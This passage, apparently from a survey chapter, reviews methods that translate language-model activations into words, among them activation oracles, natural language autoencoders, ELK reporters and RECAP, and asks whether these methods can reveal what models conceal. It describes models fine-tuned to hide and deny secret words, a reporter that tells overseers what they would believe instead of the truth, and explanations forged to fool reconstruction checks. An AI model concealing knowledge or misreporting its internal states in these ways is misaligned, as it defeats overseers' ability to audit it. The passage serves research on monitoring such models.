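In the original version, the trained translator scored twice as high as the baseline, but this is weak evidence of privileged information because an answer such as Pakistan can be guessed from the name. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it tended to give long answers and the researchers counted only the first 20 words and word pieces. After shuffling made the names useless as clues, the trained translator was almost always wrong. Patchscopes kept some of its score, mostly on sports and board games, where many attempts help because there are few popular answers. An ordinary Llama given as many attempts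 but no activations got 19 per cent on each, compared with 24 and 27 per cent for Patchscopes.

Li and colleagues then took the target that had learned the shuffled facts and compared the translator's answers with the original facts. For countries, 3 per cent of the trained translator's answers matched what the target had learned, and 94 per cent matched the country that suited the name. For example, the target had learned that Aziz comes from France, but the translator would still answer Pakistan.

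An error of this kind would be hard to notice because the answer would match what people expect. In the constructed example, a similar translator would report that the film-review model judges sentiment, because such models usually do, and miss that this one uses review length. The medical researcher would get an answer already found in medical textbooks.

In the reverse test, the researchers trained the translator on the invented world and used an ordinary Llama that had never encountered it as the target. Although the target had no knowledge of that world, the LatentQA translator answered correctly 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 per cent. Scores were no higher overall when both models had learned about the invented world, though that test used people the translator had not read about.

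Li and colleagues argue that a faithful translator would have scored zero in the reverse test. This is a little strict, because the version of the dataset they used for it had at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so a translator that knows the list will sometimes guess right. But such a guess still comes from the translator's knowledge and gives no evidence about the target.

The zeros in the third version could have more than one explanation. The target had learned the invented facts, since it could complete 50 to 92 per cent of them when prompted directly. But a model can read "My name is Gravos Brixuna" without retrieving his favourite sport, so a fact stored in its weights may not appear in the activations. A simple probe averaged only 25 per cent accuracy on the target's activations, even with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so there may have been little to translate.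 The translator would also have had to produce "zephyrball", a word it had never seen. The shuffled version is the fairer test because all its answers are familiar to the translator.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models were small and that most of the tasks were short factual questions. Patchscopes and the LatentQA translator are also older than the methods researchers now favour.

### Activation oracles

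Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replied to this criticism with a translator trained on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations along with a question in ordinary language. The question contains placeholders, and at each one the program adds an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h:

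h → h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as h. Without it, an activation 20 times as long as h would swamp what the oracle had computed at that position.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for three open models and for Claude Haiku 3.5, using about a million examples. Roughly 64,000 were LatentQA questions about a model's standing instructions, and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle had to give the words that came just before or after the activations. Each oracle started as a copy of the original model and was trained only on that model's activations. The researchers then used it on fine-tuned versions of the model, so it could not have learned beforehand what the fine-tuning taught.

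In one test, 20 fine-tuned Gemma models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers told each model to reveal its word, which it did not do, and gave the oracle the model's activations. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained the secret, so the correct answers are good evidence of privileged information. Other Gemma models had learned to treat the user as a man or as a woman and to deny knowing which. The oracle correctly identified the user's gender as the model had learned it in 97 per cent of these cases, where a guess would be right half the time.

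A third test is weaker evidence. Llama models followed an instruction hidden in the prompt in base64, a standard way of encoding text. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. But any model that can decode base64 could get the instruction from the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues also built their own PersonaQA, with 100 people and shuffled facts. On the open models, an untrained copy used like Patchscopes was right about 5 per cent of the time, and the full oracle about 14 per cent. For Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35 per cent. These results contradict the claim that translators can never convey what only the target has learned, but most of the answers were still wrong. Readers also can't tell which answers to trust, because the oracle has not learned to express uncertainty and often answers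 with little evidence.

The researchers point out that a higher score may not be possible on this task, because the fine-tuned models' knowledge was brittle. The models correctly answered more than 80 per cent of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sport was hockey. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the fine-tuned models on the yes-or-no questions. On open questions, asking the model directly worked far better than translating its activations. An oracle is therefore most useful when a model conceals something or cannot use its knowledge.

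The oracles can also be applied to the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting the activations removes much of what an oracle could otherwise infer from the text. The researchers took these differences while the models processed a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An agent using the oracle's descriptions could usually tell what subject the fine-tuning had covered, such as risky financial advice. It averaged about 2 out of 5, the score for naming the rough subject, as did the same agent using the method of Minder and colleagues.

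### When the oracle paraphrases the text

Most of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby words, so it should be good at what Li and colleagues warned about, which *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) calls text inversion. If an oracle reports that a model is unsure about modular arithmetic, and "modular arithmetic" appeared two words earlier, the report may only paraphrase the text. The study therefore includes three tasks in which the nearby words do not reveal the answer, and the released Qwen3 oracles performed at or near chance on all of them.

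One of these tasks uses incomplete problems. A prompt might give a swimming pool's length and width, or only its area. The researchers looked for neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning in both cases. The model was in a different state each time, despite the identical words, because in one case it lacked information it needed. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the tests, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 such pairs. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when the problem was complete.

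In another task, Qwen had to answer an arithmetic problem immediately, and the oracle had to predict the answer from the activations just before it. The oracle kept predicting "10" and "12", even when the answer was −8369. The third task was to detect reasoning that defends an answer the user is known to prefer. The oracle's best ranking score was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, but this is a rough estimate from only 20 prompts.

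The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a model suddenly changes course with a word such as "Wait". To find out where the correct explanations came from, the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning. In one example, the model was using an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and they replaced this with a check of the last digit. The oracle read the same words as before and correctly changed its explanation to mention the units digit, but "units digit" appeared just before those words. In every edited case where the oracle's explanation changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from the text immediately before the words it read.

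The same study shows a translator using its own knowledge. Qwen3 has learned about the Tiananmen Square massacre but avoids discussing it. The oracle correctly answered yes when asked whether the model was hiding something, but it is a fine-tuned Qwen3 and has learned the same facts. An ordinary Qwen that was given only the conversation did about as well. The oracle sometimes revealed more of the censored facts when the researchers gave it no activations. They suggest that oracle training had made the model less likely to censor its answers. A reader who saw only the oracle's answer would have assumed that the information came from the activations.

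The oracles did pick up some things that the text did not show. When the researchers pushed a model slightly towards the idea of pirates, the oracle detected the push, although the model's writing barely changed and a language model that read the writing did not detect it. Oracles were also better at guessing which words had come before a short passage than a language model reading the same few words. Both tasks are close to what the oracles had trained on. *Building better activation oracles* later reported a new training recipe that makes oracles considerably more pleasant to use, but it describes the gains in capability as marginal.

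### Natural language autoencoders under the same test

With natural language autoencoders (NLAs), by contrast, Qwen usually answered questions about authors and old books better from an NLA's explanations than from the text alone, the input-only baseline. Bazzani and Mossing had removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer. They asked about an author's age and native language and a book's period because these help a model predict the next word, though chat training probably never taught it to report them.

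However, besides having access to the activations, the NLA had been trained to describe texts, while the Qwen that read the text had not. A fairer baseline would be a copy of Qwen trained to write the same kind of description from the text itself. If its descriptions worked as well as the NLA's, the NLA's advantage would have come from the training.

Much of the evidence about the authors must also have been in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 could find it there. Someone who wants to know an author's native language should therefore give the text to Opus, but Opus's answer, however accurate, can't show whether Qwen has detected it.

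Other tests by Bazzani and Mossing concern facts about the model that can't be determined from the text alone. In one, Qwen answers 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. If Qwen picks the marked option in the last question, it may have followed the square, or it might have made the same mistake without it. To find out which, the researchers remove the square from that question and ask again. A judge then has to use the NLA's explanation to identify which case occurred. An explanation that only recovered the text would not help much, because the pattern of squares is the same in both cases.

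They also used Qwen models with secret words, like those Karvonen and colleagues had used for their oracles, and injected concepts into Qwen's activations while it read unrelated text. An NLA trained on the original Qwen could not have learned in training which word was secret or which concept was injected, so if it names the right one, the information must have come from the activations.

These two scores kept rising for most of the NLA's training. The score for the black squares stopped improving after 100 of 500 steps, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that Qwen's activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. For the scores that fell with longer training, such as the one for dating books, they suspect instead that the information is present but does little to help rebuild the activation.

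Training can reward text inversion, because an explanation that quotes the original passage would help the second model rebuild the activation. Such quotations are no use to a reader who already has the text. Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this copying in a variant that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive words and word pieces from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. The variant did not score clearly worse on most of their tests, so the copying had not yet replaced the useful content.

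Some of their changes to the method concern which activations an NLA reads. The standard version reads layer 24, but for six of the secret words it did better with activations from earlier layers, even though it had never trained on them. A version that reads 28 layers at once recovered these words more often. They also tried averaging activations over long stretches of text, so that the NLA didn't have to read every position. Averaging made secret words harder to find, because the signal is strongest at the start of the model's reply. It helped with invented records, such as a licence number that Qwen made up when a tool was broken, but only until the averaged stretch was longer than the invented text.

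### Keeping the text and changing the model

The failures in these experiments require different controls. An input-only baseline shows whether the task needs activations. It should include the strongest model available if the question is about the world, and a model with the same training as the translator if the question is whether the activations helped. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also recommends running the translator without activations as a standard check. This shows what the translator would output anyway.

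Neither control catches a translator that reads a name from the activations and looks up the rest in its own memory. That requires control over what each model knows:

| The target has learned | The translator has learned | A faithful translation |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz comes from France | Nothing about Aziz | France |
| Nothing about Aziz | Aziz comes from France | No answer |
| Aziz comes from France | Aziz comes from Pakistan | France |

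The last row is the most informative, because a single answer shows which model it came from. Li and colleagues similarly propose collecting inputs on which the target and the translator disagree, and checking whether the target's activations change the translator's answer.

For knowledge learned from a dataset, one can also keep the translator fixed and compare two targets. Suppose that someone fine-tunes one copy of a model to label film reviews by length and another to label them by sentiment. She gives both a short, enthusiastic review, which both call "positive". The text, the question and the model's answer are now the same in both cases, so if the translation regularly changes with the target, the activations must be responsible. In the notation of information theory, with X for the input, M for which of the two models read it and T for the translation, she is measuring

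I(M; T | X),

the information that the translation gives about the model once the input is known. A translator that relies on the text and its own expectations scores 0 bits, however sensible its descriptions are. One that always names the right rule scores 1 bit. If it is right 75 per cent of the time for each model, the score is about 0.19 bits. Someone still has to check the words, because a translator that always named the wrong rule would also score 1 bit.

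For now, the translators that work best are copies of the model they describe, so they share most of its knowledge. Using a translator from another family of models could help keep the two sets of knowledge apart, but such a translator can be much less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it answered "Japan" for a text about paella, and its accuracy on currencies was 0 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a Llama translator.

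A translator that starts from a copy of the model made before fine-tuning at least does not start with the knowledge that fine-tuning added. The oracles started from such a copy, but the NLA that helped auditors who lacked the training data started from the audited model itself. A developer who fine-tuned the model can start the translator from the earlier version and also use that version as the second target. This does not work for knowledge from the model's original training, because no earlier version can already read and write.

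## Whether a high reconstruction score means a true description

A translation can depend on the target model's activations and still be false. Checking whether it is true requires knowing what the activations contain, and for an ordinary model nobody knows that. Researchers therefore score translations with a substitute measure, which for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) is how closely a second model can rebuild the activation from the translation.

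### The missing answer key

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary diamond vault to explain the problem. An AI system operates the vault's defences. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People watch the predicted videos and approve plans if the diamond appears to stay in place. But some plans might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. A predictor that correctly forecasts a video of the fake must represent the swap somewhere internally, even though the video doesn't reveal it.

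To extract this knowledge, developers could add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. This training could produce either of two very different reporters: a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has computed into human terms, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

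| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when there is a perfect fake, and people cannot label that case correctly. Both reporters are correct on every case that people can label correctly, so they get the same training score. If the labels contain some human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

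Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the labels. Someone who planned a theft could label it correctly even if it would fool an onlooker, and AI assistants could help people understand more complicated plans. But a reporter could then simulate the best-informed person available, and it would still fail when the vault's AI exploited something no person understands. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a bad reporter could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video.

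These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, and they say it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. Still, a similar failure has occurred with translators trained on questions with known answers. The translator that placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan gave the answer a person would guess from his name, although the target model had learned that he came from France.

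### What a claim can be true of

Some claims in a translation are much easier to check than others. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, an October 2026 draft by Kevin Denamganaï, distinguishes truths about the input, about one activation, and about the model's whole process.

Suppose an NLA describes an activation from the model that labels film reviews. "The review mentions popcorn" is a claim about the input, which anyone can check by reading the review. "The model has registered that the review is short" is a claim about the activation. "The model will answer 'positive' because the review is short" is a claim about how the model gets from the review to its answer.

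Denamganaï defines the second kind precisely. An activation settles a claim if the claim holds for every run of the model that could have produced that activation. If reviews that mention popcorn and reviews that mention crisps can lead to the same activation, the activation does not settle whether the review mentions popcorn, so a translator's description that mentions popcorn is a guess, even if it is correct.

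So someone who already has the text can learn something from a translation only where the text leaves a question open, and there she cannot use the text to check the answer.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

A reconstruction score measures how closely an activation rebuilt from a text description matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this comparison tests the wrong thing, because a description can score well by distinguishing the activation from others without correctly describing what it does.

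They imagine an NLA explanation that lists vocabulary that activates the state, such as "unfortunately", and also includes the claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The vocabulary may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed activation.

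False details can even raise the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention explanations that name the wrong king of the right dynasty. Suppose that a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty discusses King Sejong, and that always guessing the average activation would give an error of 0.50. The reconstruction errors for four descriptions might then be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Description | Error | Score |
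|---|---|---|
| A history of the Joseon dynasty | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| A history of the Joseon dynasty that discusses King Sejong | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A history of the Joseon dynasty that discusses King Taejong | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| A history of Rome that discusses Nero | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A description that names the wrong king scores higher than one that names no king, because the wrong name still indicates to the reconstructor that the passage is about one particular king of that dynasty. Training would then favour the false description over the vaguer true one. Naming the wrong king scores only slightly lower than naming the right one, and a user who sees a score of 0.76 cannot tell that 0.80 was possible.

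*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) quotes an explanation with the same fault. In the source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation included the fact that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names in it were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

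Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own experiment fits this account. When they deleted false claims from explanations, reconstruction suffered more if the claims were related to the text. Šekrst and Geld point out that this is expected if the score measures closeness to the right activation. True claims about a text tend to be closest, so they score best on average, but a false claim that is close enough also scores well. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment provides no evidence on claims about the model's internal reasoning.

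Changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation changed the model's choices, so a defender of NLAs could argue that such words must matter. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words point to a state that influences the choice. But they say this state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and each of these would respond to the change in the same way. They make a similar point about models that seem to know they are being tested. A state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would also be more active in tests and less active when researchers made the prompts realistic.

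Some researchers prefer to test explanations by intervention. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They suspected that the model first identified Texas, so they replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If their explanation had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed to Sacramento. Such tests take much more work than computing a reconstruction score, and several descriptions of the same internal state may still fit the results.

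### True accounts against near misses

Šekrst and Geld make a conceptual argument without experiments. Denamganaï tested a closely related prediction on a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. If the score mainly measures identification, a true account of an activation should easily outscore accounts of other activations, but barely outscore an otherwise identical account with one false claim.

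The test used the NLA's own reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into an activation, and the account whose activation was closer in direction to the real one counted as the better one. This favours the NLA because a human reader never sees the real activation, and because the reconstructor was trained on the verbalizer's style of writing.

For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the account of one activation with eight accounts from other conversations. The right account won all 320 comparisons. Another model then rewrote the accounts to make them false in one respect. One account made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the rewrite changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Some rewrites only swapped synonyms, such as "benefits" and "advantages", so a judge model picked out those that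 changed the meaning.

Across 35 conversations, the true account beat these rivals 60.2 per cent of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), where chance is 50 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from 47 to 73 per cent, so the reconstructor may have had a moderate ability to tell the accounts apart, or none. Changing two or four claims did not make the task clearly easier.

Lightly paraphrasing an account while keeping every claim true increased the reconstruction's error more than making one claim false. Measured as the angle between activations, the error rose by 1.78 degrees with the paraphrase and by 0.06 degrees with the false claim. Replacing the account with one from another conversation increased the error by about 24 degrees on average.

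A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor is unlikely to explain a high reconstruction score. The median rewrite that preserved an account's meaning moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as substituting another conversation's account did. Shuffling the account's words moved it 15.2 per cent as far.

The design could make the NLA's reconstructor look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original accounts were true, and counted an edited claim as false if its new content did not appear in the conversation. But when Lek and colleagues checked explanations from a released NLA for the same Qwen model, the source text contradicted or failed to support 93 per cent of the claims. Where the original claim was false, the test compared two false claims, and even a perfect reader could only have guessed between them.

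The test also covers only one trained NLA, and its reader is a model. All the edited claims are about the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could check them. Denamganaï has not yet tested how well a reader with only the transcript would do. Claims about what a model plans or intends matter more for oversight, and they could be easier or harder to tell apart.

A separate audit of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B points in the same direction. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took 1,517 specific claims from explanations of web text, changed each to a false alternative, and measured the drop in reconstruction. For a claim c in an explanation z, the drop is

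Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed),

where r is 0 for a reconstruction no closer than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The explanations had an average r of 0.84, but only about 2 per cent of the claims produced a drop of more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, since a check with a topic known to be in the activation detected it only 28 per cent of the time.

Many of the details may never have been in the activations. Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the general topic. If the details are absent, the best explanation would leave them out, but the training process does not train the verbalizer to omit what the activation doesn't contain.

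### More information and more false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not directly reward faithful explanations, but they claim that explanations grew more informative as reconstruction improved. Anthropic wrote more boldly in its public announcement that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads this will treat an explanation as testimony, or take the absence of a suspicious explanation as proof of innocence.

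Lek and colleagues tested the more careful claim by training new NLAs for three open models and measuring information and truth separately. They measured information with pairs of sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model had to identify who lent the book, once using the explanation for the right sentence and once using the explanation for the other. Both explanations might mention Alice, Bob and lending a book, so the right one helps more only if it conveys who lent the book to whom.

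At the start of the main training, the right explanation typically made the correct answer 2 to 3 times as probable as the wrong explanation did. Within a few hundred updates, this ratio had risen to between 3 and 11, depending on the model, so the explanations had become more informative. Over the same training, the share of claims unsupported by the source text also rose, as did the number of unclear or contradictory sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their models.

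An index that combined unsupported claims and writing faults had correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 with the reconstruction score. Any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, so these figures do not show that better reconstruction requires more false claims. Lek and colleagues leave that question open.

Denamganaï describes a more direct experiment by Zhang and Turner (2026), who deliberately began training one NLA on implausible descriptions. Its final reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that began with ordinary descriptions. A judge model found 0.7 per cent of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent of the second's. Such similar scores, despite the gap in plausibility, are hard to explain if reconstruction strongly favours true descriptions, although a model's judgement of plausibility is not a measure of truth.

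A claim that the text does not support is not necessarily false either. If a model plans to end a poem with "rabbit" and an explanation mentions the plan, the explanation is correct, but a strict judge would count the claim against it because the earlier text does not support it. Lek and colleagues say that they measure whether the source supports an explanation, not whether the explanation correctly describes the model's computation. The measured rates therefore probably overstate how much is false, though planning cannot account for the wrong names for Jonn Hart.

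### Rewarding a range of possible activations

Lek and colleagues also propose a change to the reward, which they call Flow-NLA. It addresses a blind spot in ordinary reconstruction. The reconstructor has to make one guess, so its best guess depends only on the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. If every activation and every guess has length 1, the smallest possible average error is

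2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is that average and ‖μ‖ is its length.

Suppose there are only four possible activations, pointing right, left, up and down, and all are equally likely. Their average is zero, so without an explanation the error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" provides 1 bit of information by ruling out up and down. But the average of right and left is also zero, so the error is still 2 and the explanation earns no reward.

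Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation along with the explanation, and trains it to recover the original. If the true activation points right, the noise may leave a point about midway between right and up. The word "horizontal" then settles which of the two it was. The reward adds up the reconstructor's errors over many levels of noise:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ.

Here ε is the noise the researchers added, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, E is the average over random draws of noise, and λ runs from mostly noise to mostly signal. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" now raises the reward by about 1 bit's worth.

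The researchers compared the two kinds of training on the same three models. The behaviour score in the table measures how well a judge model can predict from an explanation whether the target model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

| Model | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Behaviour score, ordinary NLA | Behaviour score, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
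| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA's explanations contained fewer unsupported claims for all three models and about 35 to 50 per cent fewer writing faults. They were about as useful as the ordinary ones for questions about the source text. The behaviour score fell for two of the models. The method is also harder to train, because the range of activations that fits an explanation keeps changing as the verbalizer learns.

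Most claims were still unsupported, and the theory does not explain why the others improved. Naming the wrong king could help a reconstructor remove noise, just as it helps a reconstructor guess an activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording, and that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged all the explanations.

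### Training the target model

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead, so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to one of the target's layers and trains them together with the model. The quantity to minimise becomes

L = L_language + w × L_predictors,

where the first term measures how badly the model predicts text, the second measures how badly the predictors recover the chosen facts, and w sets how much the second term counts. After training, newly fitted probes test whether the facts are there, in case the original predictors and the model have adapted to each other.

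Dingeto first tried this on small models trained on stories and marketplace scenes made by filling in a template, so that every fact was known. With ordinary training, the NLAs developed private codes in all five runs. The reconstructor relied on words that were false, and those words mostly stopped affecting the reconstruction when Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor. With RECAP, new NLAs described the chosen facts almost perfectly and no codes appeared. Prediction error rose by 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

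The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were whether each word on a set list had recently appeared in the text. With RECAP, 44 per cent of the words the verbalizer named had appeared, compared with 6 per cent without it. A probe was more reliable, ranking the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP.

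The probe also helped detect deliberate deception. In one test, an attacker replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. Choosing the word this way avoided about 87 per cent of the drop in score that the lie would otherwise have caused. The probe still detected the lies with a ranking score of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but did no better than chance on the ordinary model.

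The extra prediction error was 0.010 nats for 64 chosen words, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.14 to 0.20 nats for 512 words, which raises the model's perplexity by about 15 to 22 per cent. If the extra training stops, the facts become hard to read again within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning.

A larger limitation is that somebody has to choose the facts in advance. RECAP gave the probe no advantage for words outside the chosen set. The method also changes the model that people want to learn about. A developer could use it to keep review length readable in her next model's activations, but this would not tell her what her present model had learned. Even a fact that can be read reliably may have no effect on what the model does. In Dingeto's tests, altering the activations at that layer barely changed the model's behaviour.

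### Planting the answer

Researchers can also get an answer key by planting the internal state themselves. The two film-review models, one trained to use length and the other sentiment, are examples, as are the models with secret words. Denamganaï recommends planting knowledge to test claims that a transcript cannot settle, and describes three ways to do it.

There are three ways to give a model information that is missing from the text a reader sees. The first is to push the model's activations in a known direction while leaving the text unchanged. A reader with only the text has to guess, so any success beyond chance must come from the activations. But the push may produce activations unlike any that ordinary text would cause. The second is to give the model an instruction and remove it from the transcript the reader sees. This is more natural, although the model still received the instruction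 as text. The third is to fine-tune the knowledge into the model, which is closest to how a model learns from data.

When researchers fine-tune a model, they know what the training data contained, but the model may have learned something different. The models trained on biased coins learned a stronger bias than the data contained, so grading their reports against the data would count a faithful report as wrong. Denamganaï, Cooney and colleagues (2026) found that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the model learned what they intended, for example from its behaviour in other situations.

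Planted knowledge may also be unusually easy to find. Fine-tuning on a single subject leaves traces that more varied training weakens. Denamganaï cites a 2026 study by Szablewski and colleagues in which the training method strongly affected how readable such models were. A translator that finds 90 per cent of planted secrets could find a much smaller share of what a model learned without anyone intending it.

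Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where people need it least. Researchers can confirm that a model plans its rhymes or that faulty training data made it answer in Russian. But they have not planted the hidden objectives of deployed models, so they have no known answer to check an explanation against and may have no other way to find such an objective.

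They suggest that NLAs should at least list claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does. To test a claim about what an activation does, a researcher can edit the claim and check whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, she can steer the model in the direction of that change and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. She should also report how often the NLA is wrong about the input, and assume it is wrong at least as often about the model's thinking. That assumption is cautious but untested, because testing it would require ground truth about the model's thinking, which is missing.

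## Whether readers can predict the model from its explanations

Researchers have no verified account of a model's reasoning to check its explanations against, but they can record its answers. Some therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict how the model will respond to inputs the reader has not seen. If it does, the reader has learned something real about the model. Others reply that this does not make the explanation faithful, because a false account of how a model works can still lead to correct predictions.

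### Predicting answers to changed inputs

In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a test called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees an input, the model's answer and an explanation, then predicts how the model will answer changed versions of the input. Researchers compare these predictions with the model's actual answers. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as testing how an explanation generalises around a single decision.

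The film-review model from the constructed example can show how the scoring works. It labels a short, enthusiastic review "positive", and a tester writes 20 changed versions. Eight are long but still enthusiastic, and the model calls seven of them "negative". Eight are short but full of complaints, and the model calls seven of them "positive". The other four are long and full of complaints, and it calls them all "negative". Three readers each get a different explanation of the original label:

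| Explanation | Predictions made | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The reviewer liked the film" | 20 | 6 | 30% | 100% |
| "Short reviews are positive and long ones negative" | 20 | 18 | 90% | 100% |
| "Short reviews are positive" | 8 | 7 | 88% | 40% |

Precision is the share of a reader's predictions that are correct, and coverage is the share of changed inputs for which the explanation lets her make a prediction. The last explanation is nearly as precise as the one above it, but it doesn't help with long reviews. A test that reported only precision would favour explanations that apply to very few cases.

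The scores also need a baseline. Someone who saw no explanation and always guessed "negative" would be right 12 times out of 20, twice as often as the reader who believed the explanation about liking the film.

The tester's choice of changes matters just as much. If all 20 versions had been long and full of complaints, the first two explanations would both have scored 100 per cent. An explanation that mentioned commas instead of length might do well even on the original 20, since long reviews usually have more commas. Only long reviews with few commas, or short ones with many, would expose the mistake, and the tester will write those only if she thinks of commas. A high score is therefore evidence for an explanation only over the alternatives that the tester thought to distinguish from it.

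### Concept explanations with a model as the reader

Poché and colleagues wanted to compare many explanation methods, which would have required too many human participants, so they used language models as readers. These readers had to predict the outputs of classifiers, such as one that names a person's profession from a short biography. Each method divided the classifier's activations into concepts. It described each concept by the words that activate it most, such as "surgery", "operation" and "scalpel", and rated how much the concept counts towards each profession.

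The reader received these descriptions, usually along with some texts and the classifier's answers to them. It then had to predict the classifier's answers to new texts. These came without explanations, because an explanation could give the answer away. The score was the share of new texts for which the reader correctly predicted the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the reader and ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method and prompt for about $7. The best method was non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each activation by adding concepts and never subtracting them. Its explanations beat having no explanation in 65 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Explanations from two older methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, won only 47 and 44 per cent, which is slightly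 worse than having no explanation.

Singular value decomposition does well on several of the usual measures of concept quality, some of which are based on how much of the activation's information the concepts preserve. Those measures correlated somewhat with the reader's scores (rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.46). But concepts can preserve an activation's information well and still be of little use to a reader. The same could be true of explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that get a high reconstruction score.

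The explanations made a clear difference only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With the real names, they found no difference between giving explanations and withholding them. GPT-4o-mini can recognise a surgeon's biography by itself, so it can match a good classifier's answers most of the time without learning anything about the classifier. Hiding the names removes this shortcut but makes the test less realistic. A developer knows what her model's labels mean, so the explanations might help her as little as they helped GPT-4o-mini when it saw the real names.

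### Comparing what explanations cite with what changes the answer

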